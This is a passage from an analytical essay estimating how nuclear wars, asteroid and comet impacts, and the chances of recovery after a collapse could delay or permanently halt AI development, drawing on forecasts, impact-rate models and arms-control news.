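A few detonations on a battlefield, in Ukraine for example, would leave all the chip factories and nearly all the data centres standing. Even by Toon's estimates, ten Hiroshima-sized weapons would send up only about 0.5 Tg of soot. AI companies would be more likely to lose capital than hardware, because investors might put off new data centres for a year or two after the first nuclear attack since 1945. The delay would be longer if the weapons hit one of the few places the industry can't do without. Strikes on South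 Korea could destroy two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and strikes on Taiwan would have much the same effect on chip supply as a conventional war there. An electromagnetic pulse weapon over the United States could shut down much of the world's AI computing until engineers repaired the grid. These cases would delay AI development by a few months to several years.

A war between India and Pakistan would also leave the chip supply chain intact, since neither country makes the critical parts of leading AI chips. Both countries train many software engineers, but most of those who work on frontier AI live elsewhere. If Reisner is right about the soot, the war would kill tens of millions of people, disrupt trade, and perhaps delay AI development by a year or two. With 5 Tg of soot, food prices would rise everywhere, and poor countries that import food would suffer most. The United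 States could feed itself and would probably keep building data centres.

The larger regional cases would be much worse for AI. Taiwan and South Korea import most of their food and nearly all their fuel. If exporters kept their grain at home, both countries would have trouble feeding the workers who make chips, even with the factories undamaged. With 37 Tg of soot, the United States would lose 60% of its food supply and China 75%, and governments would probably divert electricity, transport and labour from AI to food production. The climate would take about a decade to recover, and industry longer, so AI development would be delayed.

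But the 47 Tg case requires 500 warheads of 100 kilotons each. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 350 in the two countries at the start of 2025, most of them probably smaller. If the countries used between half and two-thirds of these, their war would fall between the 5 Tg and 16 Tg scenarios, even if Robock and Toon are right about the fires. At 16 Tg the American food supply hardly changes, though China's falls by about 40%. AI development would then probably continue in the United States, but with far fewer new chips. A delay of two to ten years therefore seems more likely than a setback.

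In a full exchange between the United States and Russia, AI development would lose nearly all its inputs within days. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and its largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, close to Washington and the Pentagon. Russian planners would also have reason to attack power stations, ports and large cities, where most AI researchers live. ASML makes its lithography machines in the Netherlands with mirrors from Germany, and both countries belong to NATO. Taiwan and South Korea might escape attack if China stayed out of the war, but would lose their customers and imports of fuel, food and machinery.

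The war would be a setback even without nuclear winter. The estimate of 360 million direct deaths does not depend on soot, and survivors would have to restore farming, power and transport before anyone could build a chip factory. The parts of the chip industry depend on one another, so they would have to recover together. Recovery would probably take several decades, and longer if the cooling were severe. An exchange of 400 warheads, mostly on military targets, might leave enough of the industry to recover in ten or twenty years.

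Some AI would survive such a war, because copies of trained models would exist in countries that were not hit. If 4% of the remaining chips failed each year, 44% would still work after twenty years. People in Australia or Brazil might go on using old models for a generation without being able to train much better ones.

A full exchange would stop AI development permanently only if it killed everyone or left survivors whose descendants never rebuilt. Extinction is unlikely even on the worst estimates in the table, which leave about a billion people alive. Australia could still feed itself with 150 Tg of soot in the atmosphere because its wheat would suffer little, and New Zealand would also do better than most countries. The survivors' descendants might still never return to building AI.

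### What the record since 1945 can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but 81 years without use is consistent with a wide range of annual risks. If the probability of use was a constant *h* each year, the probability of getting through 81 years was (1 − *h*)^81. That is 92% if *h* is 0.1%, 44% if it is 1% and 19% if it is 2%. It falls to 5% when *h* is about 3.6%, so the record is evidence against rates above that, but it is only weak evidence for choosing between 0.1% and 1%.

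A standard way to get a single estimate is to start with every value of *h* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the 81 years without nuclear use. The probability of use in the next year is then 1/(81 + 2), or 1.2%. Another common starting assumption gives about half that. These estimates cover any use of nuclear weapons. A full exchange must be less likely, because it requires at least one use and then escalation.

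The rate has not been constant. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine. Its captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and another officer aboard, Vasily Arkhipov, reportedly talked him out of it. In November 1979, a training tape caused American warning screens to show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

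These incidents suggest that the risk was higher than the number of years without nuclear war would indicate. But they also show that more than one thing had to go wrong for war to start. If Petrov had passed the warning on, his superiors would still have had to believe it and order an attack. A fair estimate of the risk has to multiply the frequency of such incidents by the probability that each one leads to war, and historians disagree greatly about that probability.

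The absence of nuclear wars so far is real but weak evidence that they are unlikely. One objection is that nobody would be here to notice if a nuclear war had killed everyone, which is the reasoning Shulman and Bostrom applied to the evolution of intelligence. It has less force for nuclear war, because even a full exchange would probably leave a billion people alive, and a smaller war would leave nearly everyone alive.

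### Forecasts of nuclear war

Forecasts of "nuclear war" differ mainly because they concern different events: any use of a nuclear weapon, ten million deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity, or extinction. The table below converts each forecast into a constant yearly hazard rate *h* by solving *P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*, where *P* is the probability over *n* years.

| Event | Who estimated it | By | Probability | Rate per year |
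|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any detonation | Metaculus forecasters, cited in 2026 | 2050 | 35% | 1.8% |
| 10 million dead | Nuclear experts, 2024 | 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 10 million dead | Superforecasters, 2024 | 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| A tenth of humanity dead | Nuclear experts, 2022 | 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| A tenth of humanity dead | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| A billion dead | Conference participants, 2008 | 2100 | 10% | 0.11% |
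| Extinction | Conference participants, 2008 | 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction | Nuclear experts, 2022 | 2100 | 0.55% | 0.007% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.074% | 0.001% |

The oldest figures come from the Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected guesses from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people by 2100. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes may worry about them more than most. It matters now mainly because later writers often quoted it.

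More careful estimates came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They debated in teams and tried to persuade one another before giving final answers. The nuclear experts thought the death of a tenth of humanity twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about seven times as likely.

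The institute then worked with the Open Nuclear Network, which aims to reduce nuclear risks, on a study covering a shorter period. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars. The experts also know more about how crises develop, so it is reasonable to treat the two figures as a range.

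The estimates are not fully consistent. The superforecasters' answers of 2022 and 2024 imply almost the same yearly rate, about 0.05%, although one death toll they considered, a tenth of humanity, is about eighty times the other, ten million people. Any war that killed a tenth of humanity would also have killed ten million, so a war that kills at least ten million should be clearly more likely. Different people answered in the two years and the forecasts cover periods of different lengths, which may explain some of the inconsistency. The inconsistency also suggests that forecasters cannot distinguish such small probabilities very precisely.

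The most recent estimates of the chance that any nuclear weapon will be used are second-hand. *Composite model* (2026), a private web page from June, reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 35% chance of a nuclear detonation by 2050 and about an 11% chance of a thermonuclear war by 2070. It does not give the exact wording of the questions, which matters a good deal for interpreting the figures. The page's own model of great-power war multiplies a historical rate of about 1% a year by three to six, based on the investor Ray Dalio's theory of historical cycles. There is little reason to trust the multiplier. The 35% Metaculus estimate is more useful, and its yearly rate of 1.8% is not far above the 1.2% that the record since 1945 suggests.

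If the annual chance of any nuclear detonation is 1.8% and that of a nuclear catastrophe causing ten million deaths is 0.05% to 0.24%, then about 3% to 13% of first uses would lead to a catastrophe of that size. This estimate is rough because it combines forecasts from different groups. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked forecasters and experts about both first use and subsequent escalation. Escalation matters for AI because a few detonations would probably only delay it, while a full exchange could set it back by decades.

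Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. *Composite model* presents this as an estimate of extinction, but Ord's term also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers. His estimate is therefore the closest of these to the probability that nuclear war permanently stops AI development. If 0.1% is about right, people could eventually resume AI development after nearly any nuclear war that interrupted it.

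No forecast uses exactly the threshold that matters for a setback. Ten million deaths is too low, because a war between India and Pakistan could kill that many and leave the AI industry nearly intact. A threshold of a tenth of humanity is too high, because a full exchange without much soot could set AI back by decades without killing that many people. The 360 million direct deaths in the largest scenario would be only about 4% of the world's population. The yearly probability of a nuclear war that causes a setback therefore probably lies between about 0.05% and 0.2%, or between 1% and 4% over twenty years.

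### Arms control in 2026

Most of these estimates predate the expiry of New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When it expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part.

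Little had come of the promised talks by the summer. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a source said in August that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi of China signed a declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date for the talks and announced no negotiations on limiting weapons. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

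The end of New START changed less in practice than it might seem, because inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) puts the US and Russian arsenals at about 4,000 warheads each, with about 1,700 of those on strategic missiles and bombers. Both countries could now load more of their remaining warheads onto these missiles and bombers. China has over 600 warheads, and analysts expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030.

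For AI development, the size of these arsenals matters less than the probability that anyone uses them. New START allowed enough warheads to destroy most of what the industry needs, so several hundred more would mainly add soot and lengthen the recovery. The greater danger is that each government will know less about the other's forces and assume the worst in a crisis. But on the day the treaty expired in February, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contact, which had been suspended since 2021. That contact could help officers check a false alarm before their leaders act on it.

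## Asteroid impacts: how large, how often and with how much warning

A large enough asteroid could interrupt AI development much as nuclear winter could, by darkening the sky and ruining harvests far from the impact. Smaller asteroids hit the Earth much more often but damage only one region. An asteroid probably has to be at least about 1 kilometre in diameter to cause worldwide harm, and astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids above that size.

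### How an impact does damage

An asteroid's destructive power comes from its kinetic energy, *E* = ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, while doubling the diameter increases the mass, and therefore the energy, eightfold.

Take a stony asteroid 1 kilometre across, with a density of 2,600 kilograms per cubic metre, that arrives at a typical speed of 20 kilometres per second. Its volume is about 5.2 × 10⁸ cubic metres and its mass about 1.36 × 10¹² kilograms, so

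*E* = ½ × 1.36 × 10¹² × (2 × 10⁴)² ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ joules.

A megaton of TNT releases 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the impact would release about 65,000 megatons, roughly 150 times the energy of the 4,400 warheads in the largest nuclear war described above. The harm would be less than 150 times as great, because an attacker would aim the warheads at cities, while an asteroid would probably hit the ocean or thinly populated land.

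Objects about 50 metres across usually explode in the air. One of roughly that size exploded near the Tunguska river in Siberia in 1908 and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. An object 300 metres across would reach the ground with about 1,800 megatons of energy and could devastate a small country, but it would probably not change the world's climate. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a risk model in which objects smaller than 300 metres are too small to have global effects.

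An object more than about 1 kilometre across throws so much material upwards when it hits that the damage spreads around the world. Debris falling back through the atmosphere heats the air and can start fires on several continents. Dust from the crater, soot from the fires and sulphur from the vaporised rock then block sunlight. Nugent and colleagues also list acid rain and poisoning by heavy metals. An object about 10 kilometres across most likely wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and the dust from such an impact could stop plants from photosynthesising.

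Nobody has observed an impact with global effects, so researchers rely on old craters, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. The 1-kilometre threshold is therefore approximate, and the true one could be closer to 2 kilometres.

### What size would halt AI development

A 1-kilometre asteroid would destroy chip factories only if it landed in their region. Elsewhere, factories, power grids and data centres would still be standing, and the main danger to AI would be a year or more of poor harvests. Countries that import most of their food, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would face shortages first, as they would after a large regional nuclear war. This is probably the smallest size of asteroid that could delay AI development worldwide, and the delay would likely last several years.

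An asteroid would probably have to be several kilometres across to set AI development back by decades, large enough to ruin harvests almost everywhere for several years in a row. A 10-kilometre asteroid could stop AI development permanently by killing everyone, although people, unlike the dinosaurs, can store food and grow some without sunlight.

A much smaller object could also delay AI development if it struck a centre of chip production. A Tunguska-sized explosion over Hsinchu could destroy TSMC's headquarters and several of its plants, but would leave its factories in southern Taiwan undamaged. An object 300 metres across could devastate the whole island, because its blast would flatten an area about twice the size of Taiwan. Chip production would then take years to recover, much as it would after a conventional war there.

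### How often impacts happen

Astronomers estimate the impact rate by multiplying the number of near-Earth objects of a given size by the chance that each one will hit the Earth in a given year. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model based on two sky surveys, estimates that there are 830 near-Earth objects over 1 kilometre, give or take 60. Each has about a 1.9 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth per year, so one hits every 640,000 years on average. For objects over 140 metres, the average interval is about 20,000 years.

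*Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) uses a population of about 3,380 objects over 420 metres and cites an earlier estimate that each has a 1.66 in a billion chance of hitting Earth per year. Together, these figures imply one impact about every 180,000 years. This is consistent with *NEOMOD 3*, since it falls between that paper's intervals for 140 metres and 1 kilometre.

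If impacts happen independently and at a constant average rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of at least one in *t* years:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

Here *T* is the average interval. When *t* is much shorter than *T*, *P* is very nearly *t*/*T*.

| Diameter (at least) | Energy at that diameter | Average interval | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 8 megatons | 3,000 years | 1 in 3,000 | 3.3% |
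| 300 m | 1,800 megatons | 80,000 years | 1 in 80,000 | 0.12% |
| 1 km | 65,000 megatons | 640,000 years | 1 in 640,000 | 0.016% |
| 10 km | 65 million megatons | 200 million years | 1 in 200 million | 0.00005% |

The interval for 1 kilometre comes from *NEOMOD 3*. The others are rough values interpolated or extrapolated from the sizes it covers, and the one for 50 metres is the least certain. At one impact every 3,000 years, the chance of an event like Tunguska in the 118 years since the start of 1908 was only 4%. Records of bright fireballs also suggest that 10-metre objects arrive about every 10 years, while *NEOMOD 3* predicts one every 40. Small impacts may therefore be several times more frequent than the table suggests.

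Even so, a small object is very unlikely to hit a critical site. The 2,000 square kilometres flattened at Tunguska are about 1/255,000 of the Earth's surface. A 50-metre object has a 3.3% chance of hitting somewhere on Earth in the coming century, so the chance that one devastates Hsinchu is 3.3% divided by 255,000, or about 1 in 8 million. For a 300-metre object the chance is about 1 in 5 million, because the larger area it would destroy more than offsets its rarity. If the AI industry depends on ten such places, the chance that an object of either size devastates one of them is about 1 in 300,000. The true figure may be several times higher, since a blast too weak to flatten trees could still disable a chip factory.

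### What the surveys have ruled out

The figures in the table are long-run averages that ignore what astronomers know about individual asteroids. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid long enough, they can calculate its path for at least a century ahead. If it will miss the Earth, it no longer contributes to the risk over that period.

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 1 kilometre within a decade, and it came close. By August 2025 astronomers had found 874 asteroids of that size and had about 50 left to find, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), so the search was about 95% complete. The 874 already exceed the central *NEOMOD 3* estimate of how many exist. This is possible because astronomers infer most sizes from brightness, which makes pale asteroids seem larger than they are.

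Surveys have found a much smaller share of the smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020. In August 2025 NASA put the number found at 11,373, or about 45%, with about 14,000 still missing. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and colleagues, 2023) had put the share at about 38%. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025) estimates that astronomers have found only about 30% of asteroids between 100 and 300 metres.

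ESA does not consider any known asteroid a cause for concern in the foreseeable future. In November 2026 it listed 2,215 of the 43,112 known asteroids as having some chance of hitting the Earth. Most of those listed are very small and have impact probabilities far below 1%.

For asteroids over 1 kilometre, nearly all the remaining risk therefore comes from the 50 or so that are undiscovered. If each has the usual 1.9 in a billion chance of hitting Earth per year, their combined chance is about 1 in 11 million per year, or roughly 1 in 100,000 per century. That is about a sixteenth of the figure in the table. The calculation assumes that undiscovered asteroids have orbits like those of known ones. Nugent and colleagues think this assumption is broadly right, because estimates of the impact rate for objects over 140 metres have changed little in decades, even though far more of them have been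 discovered.

Some large asteroids may still be undiscovered because their unusual orbits make them hard to find. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives the example of 2009 HC82, an asteroid 2 to 3 kilometres across that orbits the Sun backwards and was not discovered until 2009.

Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* is lower still. He put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in 1,000,000 per century (reported in McAleese, 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*). As with his estimate for nuclear war, this is roughly the chance of a permanent stop to AI development. A delay is more likely, because most impacts by objects of 1 or 2 kilometres would leave survivors able to rebuild.

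### Comets and Napier's objection

Astronomers cannot catalogue long-period comets in the same way. These comets come from the far outer solar system on orbits that take centuries to millions of years, so most have never been observed near the Earth. Telescopes often find one only a year or two before it reaches the inner solar system. Long-period comets can arrive at 50 kilometres per second or more, and at that speed they carry over six times as much energy per kilogram as an asteroid travelling at 20 kilometres per second.

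Astronomers usually attribute between about 1% and a few per cent of large impacts to comets. At 5%, comets would add about 1 in 13 million per year to the chance of an impact by an object over 1 kilometre wide, nearly as much as undiscovered asteroids do. The combined chance would then be about 1 in 60,000 per century. *On the coincidence between the close passage of HD7977 and the Pliocene-Pleistocene* (2025) gives a higher comet rate, with similar numbers of 1-kilometre impacts from comets and asteroids. But that study concerns a star that passed close to the Sun more than two million years ago and may have sent extra comets inwards, so it is a poor guide to the coming century.

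The astronomer Bill Napier argued in *Hazards from Comets and Asteroids* (2008) that the standard estimates leave out much of the danger from comets. He reasoned that enough comets arrive from the outer solar system that thousands of burnt-out ones should be orbiting nearer the Sun, but astronomers have found very few. Napier suggested that the rest are too dark for telescopes to detect. He also argued that a giant comet, 100 kilometres or more across, occasionally enters the inner solar system and breaks up. The Earth might then pass through swarms of fragments for thousands of years, and dust from the comet could cool the climate even without a large impact. In *Centaurs as a Hazard to Civilization* (2015), he and three colleagues estimated that such a comet arrives every 40,000 to 100,000 years.

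The usual reply is that the missing comets have fallen apart. Harold Levison and colleagues calculated in *The Mass Disruption of Oort Cloud Comets* (2002) that if comets stayed intact, surveys should already have found about a hundred times as many burnt-out ones as they had. Astronomers have seen comets break up, but Napier's explanation requires surfaces darker than any known comet's. Infrared telescopes can also detect dark objects by their heat, and the *NEOMOD 3* estimates include data from one such telescope. The number of craters on the Moon provides a further check, since it roughly matches the number expected from near-Earth asteroids alone.

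The crater record limits how much Napier's unseen comets could add to the risk. If they hit the Earth as often as all asteroids over 1 kilometre, the chance of such an impact would still be only about 1 in 6,000 per century. The record puts a weaker limit on the risk from his giant comets, because dust leaves no craters and a few thousand years of extra impacts would hardly affect an average over millions of years. But astronomers would probably notice a comet 100 kilometres across long before it broke up near the Earth.

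### Warning and deflection

Astronomers have tested the warning system on asteroid 2024 YR4, which they discovered in late December 2024. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal asteroid warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1%, then fell almost to zero as astronomers made more observations.

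This rise and fall is normal. Early observations leave a long strip of space in which the asteroid might be on the possible impact date. If the Earth covers one hundredth of the strip, the chance of impact is about 1%. As new observations shorten the strip, the Earth covers more of it and the probability rises, until the strip no longer includes the Earth or an impact is confirmed. At the peak, the asteroid still had a 97% chance of missing.

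In June 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026 ruled that out (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). According to *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), the asteroid is about 61 metres across and cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

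If 2024 YR4 had been on course for the Earth, governments would have had almost eight years to act. NASA had already tried one method of deflection on 26 September 2022, when it crashed its roughly 570-kilogram DART spacecraft into Dimorphos at about 22,500 kilometres per hour. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026) reports that the collision changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second and shortened its orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes.

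Such a small change is useful only with enough warning. Changing an asteroid's speed along its orbit around the Sun shifts its position by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. At 2.7 millimetres per second, the shift is about 2,600 kilometres after ten years and 6,400 kilometres, the radius of the Earth, after 25. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 has about a fifteenth of the mass of Dimorphos, so the same collision could move it 6,400 kilometres in under two years, if it did not break apart. A 1-kilometre asteroid has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos. Deflecting one would take a large number of much heavier spacecraft or a nuclear explosive, and probably decades of warning.

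The result also depends on what the asteroid is made of, because rock thrown out by the collision adds to the push. ESA's Hera spacecraft is now at Dimorphos to study this. Its images show a stadium-sized crater across the asteroid's full width, one flattened side and hundreds of boulders orbiting the pair, according to *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026). No government has a deflection spacecraft ready to launch, as DART's lead scientist Nancy Chabot pointed out in Exame's *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa* (2026).

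New telescopes should provide earlier warning. ESA expects the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, inaugurated in 2025, to discover tens of thousands of new asteroids, both near the Earth and farther away. NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, will look for the heat of dark asteroids that ordinary telescopes miss. Lack of money has delayed its launch from 2026 to as late as 2028 (The Washington Times, 2026). ESA plans another infrared space telescope, NEOMIR, for the mid-2030s, to find asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun. Rubin should also spot some long-period comets years earlier than older telescopes could, but a few years' warning would probably still be too little to deflect a large one.

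## Whether a collapsed civilisation would return to building AI

Nearly every nuclear war and most asteroid impacts would leave survivors. Such a disaster would stop AI development permanently only if their descendants never completed some stage of the recovery. They would have to feed themselves, rebuild industry, make electronics and then advanced chips, and resume AI research.

Few people have studied how likely a collapsed civilisation is to recover. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*, notes that researchers who study global catastrophes neglect what happens to survivors. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, guessed that full recovery is significantly more likely than not. He called the odds highly uncertain, because nobody understands well what drives progress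 and there is almost no precedent for a disaster that kills a large share of humanity.

### Survivors and food

A population can regrow from very few people. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumed that a hundred survivors living close together would be enough, because groups of about seventy seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez puts the minimum between 100 and 1,000. She judges extinction within a generation exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died, very unlikely if 90% died in a nuclear war followed by nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, which would leave 800,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

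Her argument depends largely on the supplies left for survivors. Stocks in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks could support billions of people for only a few months to a year, so she expects violent competition after a collapse. But the same stocks might last a much smaller population up to a decade, long enough to learn to farm and fish. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming.

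Rodriguez also calculates how low each group's chance of survival would have to be for everyone to die. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. A nuclear winter would damage harvests in many places at once, so their fates would not be fully independent, and Rodriguez accepts that this would make the true figure higher.

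Farming should not be a lasting obstacle. People in several parts of the world began farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last glacial period, about 11,700 years ago. Survivors would start with domesticated crops and animals, which early farmers had to breed. Rodriguez, drawing on a book by the science writer Lewis Dartnell, thinks that with crop rotation, manure and simple iron tools, one farmer could feed five other people, who would be free to do other work.

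A bad enough climate could prevent recovery. In *Our hunter-gatherer future*, Gowdy (2019) attributes the origin of farming to an unprecedentedly warm and stable climate over the past 12,000 years. Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she researched the question in 2019 and 2020, mainly because of extreme global warming. This danger is smaller if the collapse comes in the next few decades, because it would end most emissions long before warming became that extreme. Nuclear winter would last only about a decade.

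### Hanson's twenty thousand years

Hanson estimates that once survivors could farm and share innovations, humanity would regain its present population and productivity within twenty thousand years. He assumes that their numbers would double about every thousand years, as those of early farmers did. Twenty doublings would turn 8,000 people into about 8 billion.

He had estimated such growth rates in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which fitted two million years of world output with three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each was about a hundred times faster than the one before, so if industry returned, growth would speed up long before the twenty thousand years were over. Population doubled just over seven times between the first farmers, who numbered perhaps 5 million, and the start of industrialisation in Britain, when the world had about 800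 million people.

Even a doubling every thousand years is probably too slow an estimate. Hanson himself explains that early farmers had to domesticate new plants and animals, which slowed them down, and survivors could skip most of that. People can also multiply much faster when they have enough food. Rodriguez gives the example of the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people 600 to 800 years ago, which means their population doubled every 40 to 55 years.

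The more doubtful assumption is that farming leads to industry at all.

### Whether industry would return

*Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* summarises an argument by the philosopher Karim Jebari, who thinks survivors would recover farming but doubts they would recover industry. Many societies developed farming independently, but only one industrialised without an example to follow. China and Bengal had most of the supposed ingredients, such as capital-intensive manufacturing, and still did not industrialise. Jebari concludes that Britain's industrial revolution was something of a "lucky shot".

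The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) uses China to argue the reverse. China and Europe had developed fairly independently, and both were close to industrialising in the early 1800s, which suggests that other societies could industrialise too. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China, where iron production rose sharply in the eleventh century, had also come close. Other countries began copying British factories within decades, so nobody can know whether China would have industrialised alone.

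Rodriguez tried to quantify this in a draft that she warns is probably wrong in places. She treats industrialisation as an event that could happen at any time after farming begins, with an average wait of *T* years, so the Poisson formula used above for asteroid impacts gives its probability. Her best guess is *T* = 10,000, which gives a 5% chance of industry within about 500 years and a 95% chance within 30,000. She also tries *T* = 90,000, in case Britain industrialised unusually early by luck. She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would industrialise than people who had to invent everything.

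| Influence on the second attempt | Speed compared with the first |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources, but leftover materials and machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Aversion to technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

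Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. The pessimistic *T* gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the influence she calls very speculative. Without that influence, her best guess becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. It shouldn't be dropped entirely, because it includes the scientific method, which people can learn from books. Property rights and honest courts are less certain to survive a famine. She also applies the speed-up only to the average wait, so her ranges leave out the chance of an unusually long one.

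Survivors might blame technology for the disaster and reject it. Rodriguez doubts that this would last, because every surviving group would have to keep rejecting technology, and any group that took it up again would gain an advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that military conflict would probably force societies to improve their technology. These are good reasons to expect industry to return, but weaker reasons to expect AI to return, because a society could manage without AI for much longer than without steel.

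### Coal, oil and metal

People have already extracted most of the oil and ore that were easiest to reach. Hanson thinks this would matter little, since growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that resources may become essential below some minimum. This objection is fair because Hanson's evidence comes from societies that had at least some fuel and ore within reach.

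Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, considered a world with no fossil fuels left. According to the philosopher William MacAskill's summary, he concluded that reindustrialising would be difficult. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, however, Dartnell said that survivors would struggle to get oil but that plenty of coal remains near the surface, for example in China and Russia. One American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, which Rodriguez says is twice what Britain produced in 1850. Survivors far from such a mine would be worse off, and so would people after a collapse a century or two from now. MacAskill therefore argues for leaving some fossil fuels in the ground.

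Charcoal could replace coal for some purposes. Brazil makes a large fraction of its steel with charcoal, and Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. But the supply of wood would shrink again as people cleared land for food. Wood was becoming expensive near English towns by Elizabethan times, which was one reason people turned to coal.

Electricity is easier to get than intense heat. A windmill or waterwheel can turn a generator made from magnets and copper wire, and during the Bosnian War civilians built floating generators from car alternators. Mirrors can focus sunlight to drive a steam turbine. But smelting metal and making cement require a lot of concentrated heat, and Dartnell points out that engineers have not yet found a satisfactory way to do either with solar energy.

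Metal is less of a problem, because people have moved it from mines to cities without destroying it. Dartnell says that even after a thousand years, smiths could smelt the rusted frame of a skyscraper like a rich ore.

Scarce fuel would probably slow industry down and at first confine it to places with coal, forests or rivers. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery or perhaps a few, but is much less sure there are enough for many.

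### Skills, books and past collapses

Books do not record everything that skilled people know. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described islanders in what is now Vanuatu who lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave their islands. Europeans largely stopped making concrete after the fall of Rome, although Roman concrete buildings still stood around them. Small populations are most likely to lose skills, because most pupils turn out slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up for it.

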